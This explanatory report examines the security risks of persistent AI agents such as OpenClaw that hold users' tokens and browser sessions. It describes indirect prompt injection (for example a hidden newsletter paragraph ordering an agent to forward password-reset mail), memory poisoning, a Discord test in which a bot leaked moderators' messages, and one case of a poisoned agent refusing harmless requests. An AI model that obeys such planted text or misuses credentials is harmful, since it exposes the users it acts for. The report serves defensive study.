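# Security risks of AI agents that hold a user's credentials: what platform vendors and security firms have found

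## What is an agent that keeps a user's credentials?

An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and uses the model's output to determine which tool runs next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the developer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An ordinary chatbot can suggest a reply to an email, but an agent can also send it. To do so, the agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys, tokens and browser sessions that online services use to recognise their users.

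A persistent agent runs continuously or on a schedule, and keeps its memory and credentials between tasks. The user grants access once, and the agent keeps using it unattended. This is convenient, but it creates a security risk because an agent with access to a mailbox also reads whatever strangers send there. Most security research published on this problem in 2026 concerns OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on a machine the user chooses.

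### Sorting the mail at seven

Suppose a user installs OpenClaw on a home computer and asks it by chat message to go through their inbox at seven every morning, delete the newsletters, draft replies where someone expects one, and send a summary to their phone. The agent runtime is the software that carries out this request. It connects the model to tools, files, accounts and message channels.

OpenClaw's scheduler handles the first step each morning without AI. It stores the job, wakes the agent at the right time and can deliver the result to a chat channel, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*. The scheduler runs inside the Gateway, a background process that also holds the channel connections, settings and credentials. Jobs are stored in a database and survive a restart, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, but they don't run while the Gateway is off.

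An agent's run doesn't have to start at a set time. For inbox checks, OpenClaw's developers suggest the OpenClaw "heartbeat", a looser periodic wake-up. A user can also have new mail start the run. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* describes a setup in which Google notifies a small watcher program of new mail, and the watcher forwards the email to the Gateway. Anyone who knows the address can then start the agent by emailing it, and the developers recommend passing such mail to a separate reader agent with almost no tools.

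Once active, the runtime assembles the text that the model will receive. Pirch and colleagues write this step as p = f(I, M, T, S, C), where the system prompt p (the standing instructions) depends on the agent's identity I, the relevant memory M, the available tools T, the descriptions of installed skills S and the context of the current session C. A tool is an executable program with defined arguments, such as one that searches mail. A skill is an add-on made of written instructions and often code. Users download skills from public registries such as ClawHub, and some have turned out to be malware. The model receives a skill's description, and the model's output determines which tools to call. The runtime therefore cannot execute a skill from top to bottom, and the same skill can lead to different actions from one run to the next.

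The runtime adds the morning's task after the system prompt and sends the whole list of messages to the model, which may run on the same machine or, through an API, on a provider's servers. The model returns structured text. If that text names a tool and its arguments, such as a search for unread mail from the past day, the runtime parses it and runs the tool. The runtime is conventional software, and the model never accesses the mailbox directly.

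For Gmail, that software may be gog, an open-source command-line program for more than a dozen Google services. The OpenClaw project hosts gog, which is not affiliated with Google. The user signed in once, perhaps months ago, and gog kept the resulting token. At seven, it retrieves the token and sends it to Google with the query. Google checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the mail. The check is the same whether a person, a script or a language model wrote the command.

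The runtime appends the messages to the list that already holds the user's instructions and calls the model again. The next output may call gog to move a newsletter to the trash, and the one after that may call it to create a draft, with the runtime adding each result to the list. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps, and the Gateway then delivers the summary to the phone. Pirch and colleagues note that whether the user sees the steps in between depends on the channel and on how much detail the user has configured.

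Finally, the agent may write notes that tomorrow's run will start from, such as that the user always keeps the newsletter from the children's school. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined keep such notes in text files, with long-term lessons separate from daily ones. When the conversation grows too long, the runtime compacts it into a summary, which can preserve an error or a planted sentence.

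*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides an OpenClaw agent into seven parts: the user interface, the gateway, the runtime, the reasoning engine (the model), the skill system, the memory system, and the "execution nodes", which are the file system, command line, browser and operating-system functions where the agent's actions take effect. Microsoft's Defender researchers use three broader categories that suit security work better: identity (the tokens the agent works with), execution (the tools that can change something), and persistence (the ways a change outlasts the run, such as scheduled tasks and configuration).

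According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, commands run directly on the host without asking for approval by default, and sandboxing, which confines commands to a sealed-off environment, is off until the user turns it on. The developers chose these defaults because OpenClaw, as shipped, is a personal assistant for one trusted operator. Their OpenClaw security guidance extends this to a team whose members trust each other, but explicitly excludes mutually hostile users who share one agent. However, the agent also reads newsletters, and their senders may not be trustworthy even if the operator is.

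### What the agent is holding

An API key is a long string that a service issues so that a program can identify itself. The program attaches the key to each request, and anyone who has the key can do the same until somebody revokes it. An OpenClaw user typically needs an API key to pay for the model. The limits of a key depend on the service. For example, gog can look up public YouTube channels with an API key, but it needs the user's consent through OAuth to list the user's own subscriptions.

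OAuth is a standard that lets a user approve a program's access to an account without giving the program the password. The user signs in on the service's own page, sees what access the program is requesting, and agrees. The program then receives an access token, which it sends with every request. Access tokens are usually short-lived; at Google they last about an hour.

A refresh token makes the seven o'clock run possible. It lasts much longer than an access token, and the program can exchange it for new access tokens whenever it needs them, without the user present. If the user's Google app registration has the status "Testing", refresh tokens for personal data can expire after seven days. The gog instructions therefore tell people who set up a personal app to switch it to "In production" first. This spares them a weekly login, but it also means that a stolen refresh token would no longer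 expire after a week.

The scope of a token is the list of actions it permits. The service enforces the scope, so a token without permission to delete mail permanently cannot be used to do so, whoever presents it. Gmail requires different scopes for moving a message to the trash and deleting it permanently, and gog asks the user to authorise again before permanent deletion. Yet people often grant far more access than the task needs. A setup guide for OpenClaw by the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) uses a single Google sign-in to connect the agent to calendar, contacts, documents, drive, Gmail and spreadsheets. The mail sorter needs only Gmail, and a user could have granted access to that alone, because gog takes the list of services as an argument.

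gog also has switches of its own that make it read-only or stop it from sending mail. These are useful, but they work at a different point from a scope. The switch blocks a request inside gog, before it leaves for Google, and does nothing about a request that someone makes with the same token by other means.

A session cookie is data that a website stores in the browser after login. The browser sends it back with each later page request to show that the user is still logged in. The cookie normally doesn't list permitted actions, so whoever presents it can do more or less what the user can do on that site, except where the site requires the password again. An agent that controls a logged-in browser uses these cookies without handling a password, and usually without having to pass the second login factor, because the user has already done so.

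By default, gog stores credentials in the operating system's keyring, the protected store where other programs keep passwords, or in an encrypted file. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises assuming that anything in the program's state folder may contain secrets. The configuration file may hold access tokens for the Gateway, and a credentials folder holds chat logins such as WhatsApp's. One database contains OAuth access and refresh tokens for connected tool servers. Another holds the logins for the model provider and transcripts that may include private messages and tool output.

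The current documentation describes tokens spread over several stores, with some older single files kept only for migration. Auth0, which sells identity management to developers, has instead described one flat file with a token or key for every connected service. Its more important complaint is that every skill gets the same access to the credentials, and moving them from a file to a database does not change that.

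### Who controls the machine

These agents come in three main forms, with practical differences in who controls the host, who updates the software and where the credentials are kept.

| | Host | Updates | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted runtime | The user's or employer's computer, or a server they rent | The user or employer | On the host, in files, databases or a keyring |
| Managed assistant | The vendor's cloud | The vendor | Mostly with the vendor, as tokens for connected services |
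| Browser agent | Usually a browser on the user's own computer | The vendor of the browser or extension | In the browser profile, chiefly as session cookies |

OpenClaw is self-hosted. Its founder advertised it as running on a laptop, a home server or a rented server, with the slogan "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." But if the model runs at a remote provider, the text of the emails the agent reads is sent there too, so "Your data" needs qualifying.

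Microsoft's researchers write that security work for a managed assistant centres on the scopes of identities, the rules for connectors to other services, and the boundaries around data, because the vendor maintains the runtime and its updates. Whoever installs a self-hosted assistant has to maintain these themselves and defend the machine, the add-ons and the saved state, often with a developer's other credentials within reach. A managed assistant has a professional operator in charge of patching, but it is not safe by definition, and it concentrates many customers' tokens with one company.

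The vendor writes and updates a browser agent, but the agent acts inside the user's own logged-in sessions, so the user may never grant a separate token that an administrator could inspect or revoke. Some vendors run the browser on their own servers, and the user logs in there.

Some products fit more than one of these categories. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run scheduled tasks in the cloud, even when the user's computer is off, or on the desktop, where they can reach local files. OpenClaw can also operate a web browser, in which case the host may hold session cookies in addition to everything in the state folder.

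### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

OpenClaw began as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who wanted to reach an AI model through WhatsApp. The first commit, or saved change to the code, dates from 25 November 2025. Early versions were called Clawd and Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic raised a trademark objection, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026. It took its present name on 30 January, according to its own OpenClaw chronicle. Anyone reading the early security reports or searching a company's computers for the program needs to know the names Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw. Microsoft's published search queries include all three.

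The project grew very quickly that winter. When Steinberger announced the final name, he counted more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and two million visitors in a week. By 15 February, Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors, and by May, Pirch and colleagues put the number of stars above 360,000, the sixth highest on GitHub. A star is only a bookmark, so these numbers measure attention better than use. The foundation that now runs the project has since reported 4.5 million new agents a week, without explaining how it counts them.

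In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and promised that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation and stay open and independent. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, introduced itself in the summer of 2026 with a full-time staff. It still has ties to OpenAI. Steinberger makes OpenClaw's technical decisions while leading an OpenAI team that works on shared product improvements, and OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors, though the University of Michigan is the largest.

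Version 2.0 reworked the installation, memory, skills and security features, among other things (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, September 2026). Findings from February may therefore describe software that has since changed a good deal.

On 29 September the foundation announced a separate product for organisations. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) describes it as a platform for managing persistent agents in sensitive environments, with stronger boundaries and auditing. OpenAI started the work and donated it to the foundation, which has developed it further with Red Hat and NVIDIA. The product had not reached version 1.0 when it was announced, and Lin recommended it for internal pilots. Lin also conceded that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. This is a striking admission from the project itself, though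 the announcement contains no survey to support it.

### Who assesses the risk

Two groups of companies have produced most of the assessments. The first is platform vendors, which make operating systems, clouds or agents. Microsoft is the most prominent. Its Defender researchers advise against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer, and they match the controls they recommend to Microsoft's own security products. Microsoft has also built an agent product, Scout, on OpenClaw's technology and contributes code to the project. These positions are consistent if Microsoft believes that the technology is sound but the standard deployment is not, though the company has products to sell in either case.

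Enterprise security firms make up the second group. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell companies protection against attacks, so frightening accounts of a popular new program help their sales. Outsiders can still check much of their evidence by repeating a scan or testing an attack, though it is harder to check a judgement that customers need a particular class of product. Wang and colleagues cite, for example, Cisco's scan of publicly available skills for vulnerabilities and an Oasis Security report of a way for a malicious web page to take over an agent on the visitor's own computer.

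Academic research partly balances the findings of vendors and security firms. Pirch and colleagues, at research institutes in Germany, tested four runtimes themselves, while Wang and colleagues, at Xi'an Jiaotong University, mainly survey other people's findings. The OpenClaw project also invites outside scrutiny. Its blog reports a broad audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which came about through an initiative of OpenAI, the company that funds the foundation and employs the project's founder.

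## How does text an agent reads become an action?

Suppose one of the newsletters in the seven o'clock run contains an extra paragraph in white letters on a white background. It contains instructions for any AI assistant reading the mail to forward the user's latest password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. The user doesn't see the paragraph, but the agent does, because it reads the message's text rather than viewing it on a screen. If the model responds with a command to forward those messages, the attacker has used the mailbox without learning its password.

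Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as if its user had given them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a very similar password-reset request as an example. Willison had coined the term "prompt injection" some years earlier, naming it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text typed into a form runs as a command. Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, where a user talks a model out of its own rules, because the user is the victim.

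### One stream of text

The runtime records where each piece of text came from. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, write the material it has collected at any moment as

C = (C_rules, C_user, C_agent, C_env)

where C_rules holds the standing rules, C_user the user's request, C_agent the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and C_env everything that has come in from outside, such as emails, web pages and the output of tools. A function Γ turns this collection into the model's input, x = Γ(C). The model Π returns the next action, u = Π(x), which is either a reply or a tool call.

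The risk arises when the agent adds the newsletter to the model's input. The newsletter, until then a separate item with a known origin, becomes part of one long sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) that also contains the user's instructions. A label may mark the newsletter as the output of a tool, but the label also consists of tokens, and it works only as far as training has led the model to give it weight. According to Willison, models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source.

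Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's data to the database separately, so that it never runs a surname as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in a single input. A developer also can't tell it to ignore every request in an email, because the user wants the agent to act on some of them. For example, the mail sorter should draft a reply when a colleague asks for a file. The injected paragraph is also a request in an email, so the model has to work out from wording and context that the user would object to it.

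One of the attack templates that Zhao and colleagues used puts the harmful step at the end of an ordinary checklist, and another includes a fake record of reviews so that the action appears to have approval already. Wang and colleagues describe a more technical attack, in which the text imitates the markers that separate a user's messages from the output of tools. The model may then treat part of a web page as the user's own words.

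Sometimes the runtime itself mislabels the text an agent reads. Zhao and colleagues traced how OpenClaw assembled the model's input and found that it gave messages from any member of a group chat the role "user", while tool output had a separate role. A stranger in a WhatsApp group therefore didn't have to disguise instructions as the user's.

### The confused deputy

When the model names a tool, the runtime runs it. In the newsletter example, the user's token is valid and covers sending mail, so the password-reset messages go out. Google cannot tell from the exchange who wanted them sent.

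Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The program legitimately holds some authority, and someone without that authority tricks the program into using it for them. The problem is older than AI. For instance, a compiler may have permission to write to a billing file that its users cannot change. A user can make the compiler overwrite that file by naming it as the destination for the compiler's output.

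*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists confused-deputy behaviour among the things an attacker can cause without access to the system, using only web pages, files or the responses of online services. In the paper's demonstration, an OpenClaw agent retrieved a web page containing a planted instruction and printed a string of the attacker's choosing instead of completing the user's task. The string was harmless, but a real attack would begin with the same control over the model's next output.

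The deputy's authority also limits the damage. If the mail sorter's token did not cover sending mail, the injected paragraph could still make the agent trash the wrong messages, but Google would refuse to forward any. Security teams use the term "blast radius" for everything an attacker can reach through one compromised agent. Detecting an attack is harder than limiting its damage, because the harmful request comes from the usual machine, through the usual program, with a genuine token. Microsoft's researchers note that actions taken through standard interfaces with valid credentials often resemble legitimate automation.

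### The lethal trifecta

Not every agent that reads a hostile web page can leak something. Willison named three capabilities that together make theft possible, and called the combination the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control;
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data away.

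The mail sorter gets all three from one Gmail account. The inbox contains private messages, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send mail. Removing the permission to send would help, but stolen text could still get out in many other ways. The address in a web request can contain it, including when the request loads an image or follows a link that the user clicks.

Willison lists fourteen products in which the attack worked between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave rather than by making the model immune. Willison worries more about self-hosted agents, because a user who connects an agent to tools from several sources creates a new combination, and no single vendor can block all the routes out of it.

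The trifecta is a test for data theft, but other harms don't require all three of its conditions. An agent that can delete files or transfer money can do so on a stranger's instructions without sending out any private data. Zhao and colleagues gave their simulated attackers goals that included switching off a computer's firewall and making a cryptocurrency payment. Removing one of the three conditions would not necessarily stop either.

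In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* added persistent memory as a fourth capability. The addition is useful, but memory is less essential than the other three, since data theft requires private data and a way to send it out but doesn't require memory. Palo Alto Networks also calls memory an "accelerant", which is a better description because memory changes the timing of an attack.

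### An attack that waits

Memory poisoning is planting text in an agent's saved memory or settings so that it affects later runs. If an agent has no memory, an injected instruction has to work during the run in which the agent reads it, but if it does, the attacker only needs the agent to save the instruction. Suppose Monday's newsletter says that a copy of every invoice should go to a certain address. The agent mistakes this for a preference worth remembering, adds it to its notes, and does nothing else unusual that day. On Thursday the user asks the agent to send an invoice. The runtime loads the notes as usual, and the agent sends the attacker a copy. By then the newsletter may be in the trash, and the planted sentence is stored among the user's real preferences.

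Palo Alto Networks describes a variant in which the attacker spreads the instruction over several messages. Each fragment appears harmless, and the agent later combines them from its own notes. A filter that examines one message at a time would find little. According to the same article, OpenClaw stored web content, user commands and the output of skills in the same way, without trust levels or an expiry date. The article describes scenarios but reports no tests, and it covers the software as it was in January.

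In a later test, Deng and colleagues planted an invented policy rule in an OpenClaw agent's memory, and the agent then refused harmless requests in later sessions. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two halves of such an attack separately. The "inject" cases start with clean agent files and test whether outside text can get malicious content into them. The "trigger" cases start with the malicious content already in the files and test whether it causes a harmful act during a later task. Each half has 150 cases, spread evenly over five places where an agent keeps lasting text: its instructions, its memory, its profile of the user, its description of its own persona, and its installed skills.

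With OpenClaw's default settings, attempts to plant malicious text succeeded in 65.7% of cases, and planted text led to the harmful act in 69.2%. These figures are averages over DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the five places tested, the persona file was the easiest to poison, at 71.1% on OpenClaw. Text in the instructions file led to the harmful act most often, in 77.8% of cases. Li and colleagues suggest that agents treat the persona file as less sensitive and give the instructions file more authority. Planting a whole skill was hardest on almost every runtime, because the agent has to find a package, perhaps download it, and install it.

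The two averages shouldn't be multiplied to get a success rate of about 45% for a complete attack, because Li and colleagues tested the halves separately, and text that gets into a file may be less effective than the text they planted for the second half. The averages also cover only attacks, generated by a language model, that had already worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so they don't give the odds for an arbitrary malicious email. After 1,500 generated cases, only 20.1% of the candidates for the first half and 46.1% for the second had passed the trial, and some of the rest failed because the case itself was defective. However, an attacker can select attacks in the same way, and each successful case cost Li and colleagues no more than ten cents to generate.

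### One post, many agents

A post on a shared feed reaches every agent that reads the feed, while an email reaches only its recipients. Some agents read feeds on a schedule, with nobody watching. The best-known shared feed is Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and read. Microsoft's researchers warn that one malicious thread there can reach many agents at once. They expect the practical danger to fall on agents with extensive permissions and few checks on their actions.

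An attacker can post a request for a cryptocurrency payment without knowing which agents have wallets. The post does nothing to agents without one, and writing it takes no more work for a thousand readers than for one. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) mentions a real post on Moltbook that tried to drain wallets this way. Agents that check the feed on a schedule are more useful to an attacker if they also have memory, because they can read an instruction at night and act on it when the user next asks for something related.

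### CrowdStrike's Discord test

CrowdStrike also staged its own injection on a simulated server of the group-chat service Discord. In the scenario, the server's administrator wants an OpenClaw bot to answer newcomers' questions in a public channel, and gives it a Discord API key and broad access to the server. The server also has a private channel for the moderators.

An attacker who guessed that a bot was monitoring a public channel posted a request there, disguised as a memory test, for the latest message from nearly every other channel. The bot complied, copying private messages from the moderators' channel into the public one, where any visitor could read them.

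This was a clear case of a confused deputy, because the attacker had no access to the moderators' channel but the bot did. All three parts of the trifecta were present, and the bot's public reply carried the data out. The administrator's decision to give the bot that access mattered as much as the model's mistake. A bot that answers questions in one public channel doesn't need to read the moderators' channel, and without that access the same message would not have exposed anything sensitive.

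CrowdStrike then repeated the attack with its own product, Falcon AIDR, checking prompts before the agent acted on them. The product flagged and blocked the message, which CrowdStrike itself calls a "classic" prompt injection. CrowdStrike did not name the model, say how many times it ran the test, try other wordings, or count how many innocent questions the filter would have stopped. It also chose the attack and the setting, and it sells the filter. The leak is more informative than the block because it proves that the attack can work, while one blocked message is very weak evidence of how often the filter will fail.

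### How often injections succeed

Controlled tests with many cases are better evidence of how often attacks succeed. Zhao and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, ran OpenClaw on a rented server with working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Kimi K2.5. They counted an attack as a success only if the injected text affected what the agent did and the attacker's goal was achieved.

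| Where the agent met the injected text | Attacks per model | Successes, from the best model to the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 15 (100%) for every model |
| Email | 50 | 1 (2%) to 10 (20%) |
| Document on the computer | 50 | 0 to 25 (50%) |
| Linked code repository | 4 | 2 (50%) to 4 (100%) |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0 to 10 (20%) |
| All | 169 | 18 (10.7%) to 50 (29.6%) |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest total, with 18 successful attacks, but 15 of those were in group chats, where OpenClaw gave strangers' messages the role "user". Even a better model would have had little way to detect that this label was wrong. Outside group chats, 3 of 154 attacks succeeded, or about 2%. The email row is the one that applies to the mail sorter.

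These numbers are somewhat uncertain. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the runs, although models can respond differently to the same text, and four repository attacks are too few to estimate a rate. They used another language model, GPT-5.3, to judge the outcomes, and also checked traces such as sent emails and payment records where an attack left any.

Li and colleagues provide further evidence that the runtime matters as well as the model. When all three runtimes used Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside text poisoned the agent's files in 62.0% of cases on OpenClaw, 26.7% on Anthropic's Claude Code and 6.0% on SeClaw, a runtime designed for security. SeClaw's protection made it less useful, since it completed only half of the users' legitimate tasks in this part of the test, compared with 76.0% for OpenClaw. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to OpenClaw, because the researchers had used OpenClaw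 to select the attacks.

Models have since improved a great deal. The clearest figures are in the 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests of an agent that operates a web browser, with ten attack attempts in each of 129 environments. VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of the attempts succeeded when the model was reasoning at length without additional safeguards. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rate fell to 0.5%.

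No attack succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, in the browser test's 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

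This is real progress, but it doesn't automatically carry over to a self-hosted agent. The browser results are for Anthropic's own software, and somebody who connects an Anthropic model to OpenClaw may not get the same safeguards. Neither of the two large OpenClaw tests included Opus 4.8 or anything newer. Models that resist known attacks can also be vulnerable to new ones. The best attack in *AgentDojo*, a widely used test from 2024, originally succeeded 53.1% of the time, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). When Li and colleagues ran the test on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, no more than 1% of attacks worked. Yet their own newer attacks got malicious text into OpenClaw's files more than 60% of the time with the same two models.

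PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on every provider's leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in showing that attacks succeed. Anthropic has the opposite interest, so it is useful to have results from both.

### A small rate and many attempts

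A persistent agent reads outside text all day, and a patient attacker can keep writing. If each hostile text succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n texts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With safeguards, the Opus 4.8 browser agent had an attack success rate of 0.5% per hostile text. At that rate, if one hostile text arrives per day, the chance of at least one success passes 50% on day 139 and reaches 84% after a year. This calculation counts only hostile texts, not all the mail the agent reads. None of these tests measured how many hostile texts an ordinary inbox receives, and for many users the number may be very low. But one success can be enough to cause harm, especially if it leaves a note in the agent's memory.

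An agent can still be vulnerable to attack after scoring zero. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Willison makes the same point about products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

The assumption that attempts are independent is questionable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of that older model in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but over 99% for a hundred, which is much too high. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some situations and nearly always fail in others, so further attempts add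 less and less. The 84% for a year is therefore probably too high as well. Still, the measured rate rose more than thirteenfold between one attempt and a hundred, so the rate for a single attempt is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker.

If 1,000 agents read a malicious post in a shared feed and each has a 0.5% chance of following it, the expected number of compromised agents is five, whether or not the agents respond independently. But agents that use the same model and runtime are likely to respond in similar ways, so most posts may compromise none of them, and an occasional post may compromise hundreds.

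## What can be done with an agent's tokens and browser sessions?

An attacker can steal an agent's credentials and use them elsewhere, or leave them in place and get the agent to make the requests, as when instructions in a newsletter cause the mail sorter to forward password-reset messages. A remedy for one often does little about the other, because of how services issue and cancel access.

### From consent to revocation

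*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lets a program obtain access either on its own behalf or with the account owner's approval. OpenClaw's login for a ChatGPT account is a typical example of access with the owner's approval. It connects the agent to a model, but connecting one to a mailbox takes much the same steps.

According to OpenClaw's *OAuth*, the runtime begins by generating a random secret v and a challenge derived from it. The usual derivation is

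c = H(v)

where H is a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The runtime opens OpenAI's login page and sends c with the request. Once the user has signed in and agreed, OpenAI redirects the browser to an address on the user's own computer, with a short-lived code attached. The runtime then sends OpenAI the code and v. OpenAI hashes v and compares the result with c, so somebody who intercepts the code alone cannot redeem it. OpenClaw stores the access token, the refresh token, the expiry time and an account identifier.

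All this protects the login itself. Afterwards, an ordinary token works for anyone who presents it, just as a cloakroom ticket does.

Some providers rotate refresh tokens, meaning they issue a new one each time a program renews its access and cancel the previous one. If a thief and the agent hold the same token, whichever uses it second presents a cancelled one, and the provider can tell that two parties have it. For programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as desktop apps, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) requires providers either to rotate refresh tokens or to tie them to a cryptographic key.

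Rotation also produces false alarms. OpenClaw's developers say that users who log in through both OpenClaw and a coding tool can later find themselves logged out of one, because each program's refresh can cancel the other's token. A user who has seen this a few times may well ignore the same symptom when a thief causes it.

A program is usually told when its access token will expire, but the original OAuth standard has no field for the refresh token's expiry. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft by a Google engineer, proposes adding one, along with a field for when the user's authorisation ends. Google cancels a refresh token after six months without use. This helps with forgotten apps, but it doesn't stop an agent that checks mail every morning or a thief who uses the token regularly.

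Revocation deliberately ends a grant. The user can remove an app's access in the account settings, or the app can ask the provider to cancel its token. According to the summary in Muonics' *Oauth Workgroup RFCs*, a revocation request cancels the token and, "if applicable", others that came from the same approval. The qualification matters because some services check only an access token's signature and expiry time before accepting it, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires, up to an hour later.

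Deleting OpenClaw or gog from the computer removes the local copy of the token but does not revoke it. The approval remains in the user's account, and any stolen copy of the token keeps working.

### Why a new password may not be enough

A thief can use a stolen refresh token without entering a password or a second login factor. The user already passed both checks when approving the app, and refreshing is designed to work without the user present. Turning on multi-factor login after a theft therefore doesn't affect existing tokens unless the provider cancels them as part of the change.

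Providers treat password changes differently. When a user changes their Google password, Google cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes but not those that cover only other services, such as the calendar or the user's documents. A new password would therefore stop a refresh token stolen from the mail sorter. It also makes a broad grant that includes Gmail easier to cancel than a narrow one that doesn't. An API key isn't tied to the user's password, so changing the password does not affect it.

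Session cookies raise the same problem, because a thief who copies one into another browser resumes a session that has already passed the login checks. Some sites detect a change of device or country and require a new login. Many end all other sessions when the password changes, though some leave this to a separate "log out everywhere" button. Logging out locks out the thief only if the site cancels the session on its server, because deleting the cookie from the user's browser doesn't affect the thief's copy.

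| What the user does | Stolen access token | Stolen refresh token | Stolen session cookie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on multi-factor login | Usually works until it expires | Usually keeps working | Usually keeps working |
| Changes the password | May work until it expires | Depends on provider and scope | Depends on the site |
| Logs out of the site | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops if the server ends the session |
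| Revokes the app's access | May work until it expires | Stops working | Keeps working |
| Deletes the agent | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working |

### Two routes, and what the logs show

A thief with a refresh token can keep using it without the agent, through other software in another country, even after the user switches the computer off. The thief may also need the identifier and secret of the app that obtained the token, but a desktop program usually keeps those on the same machine. Infostealers, a kind of malware, collect credentials in bulk for use elsewhere, and some malicious or careless skills also leak keys.

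When someone uses a stolen token, the provider sees requests from an unfamiliar network address, perhaps at an odd hour or at a much higher rate than usual, and defenders can look for these signs.

An attacker who misuses a token in place never sees it. They can do only what the agent's tools allow, and only while the agent is running and following the planted text. But the requests come from the usual address, through the usual program.

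On an ordinary morning, Google's record shows the mail sorter searching for new mail, reading it, moving newsletters to the trash and creating a few drafts. On the morning of the attack, it shows the agent searching, reading, sending one message and trashing another. The send request stands out if the agent has never sent mail before, but if it sends a dozen replies every day, only the message's recipient and contents are unusual.

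Only the agent's own transcript would show that a paragraph in a newsletter prompted that message. OpenClaw keeps these transcripts on the host, where any process with access to the files can read them. An investigator needs them, but an attacker who can run commands on the same machine could probably alter them first.

A company's logs may not identify the agent. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, chief executive of the identity-security firm Orchid, describes an agent that onboards new employees. It connects to personnel records, payroll, ticketing and other systems, and some of those connections may use a "borrowed human account". The log then lists the agent's actions under an employee's name. Katmor's firm sells products for managing such accounts, but any administrator can check for the problem by looking at which accounts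 the agents use.

Microsoft's researchers look for further evidence on the host. One of their published searches finds agent runtimes that start command shells or download programs, and they tell analysts to prioritize cases where those programs access credential stores, install packages or contact unusual destinations. An agent that normally uses the command line would trigger this search every day, so someone still has to know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

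### Access that survives a cleanup

Microsoft's researchers also list new OAuth consents as a way for an attacker to keep control without leaving ordinary malware behind. A stolen mail token can't approve another app because approval requires a logged-in session, which an agent has when it controls the user's browser. If planted text gets the agent to open a consent page and click the approval button, the provider issues tokens to the attacker's app.

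The tokens issued to the attacker's app have never been on the user's computer. The user can wipe the computer and revoke the agent's own access, and the app will still work, because the provider treats it as approved separately from the agent. To cut off the app's access, the user has to remove it from the account's list of connected apps, where it may have a name like "Calendar Helper".

Microsoft publishes a search that organisations can use to list highly privileged apps, showing whether each app's publisher is verified, how many users have approved it and what it is allowed to do. The search requires App Governance, a Microsoft product. With or without it, an administrator investigating an agent compromise has to check the approvals at each provider as well as the files on the host.

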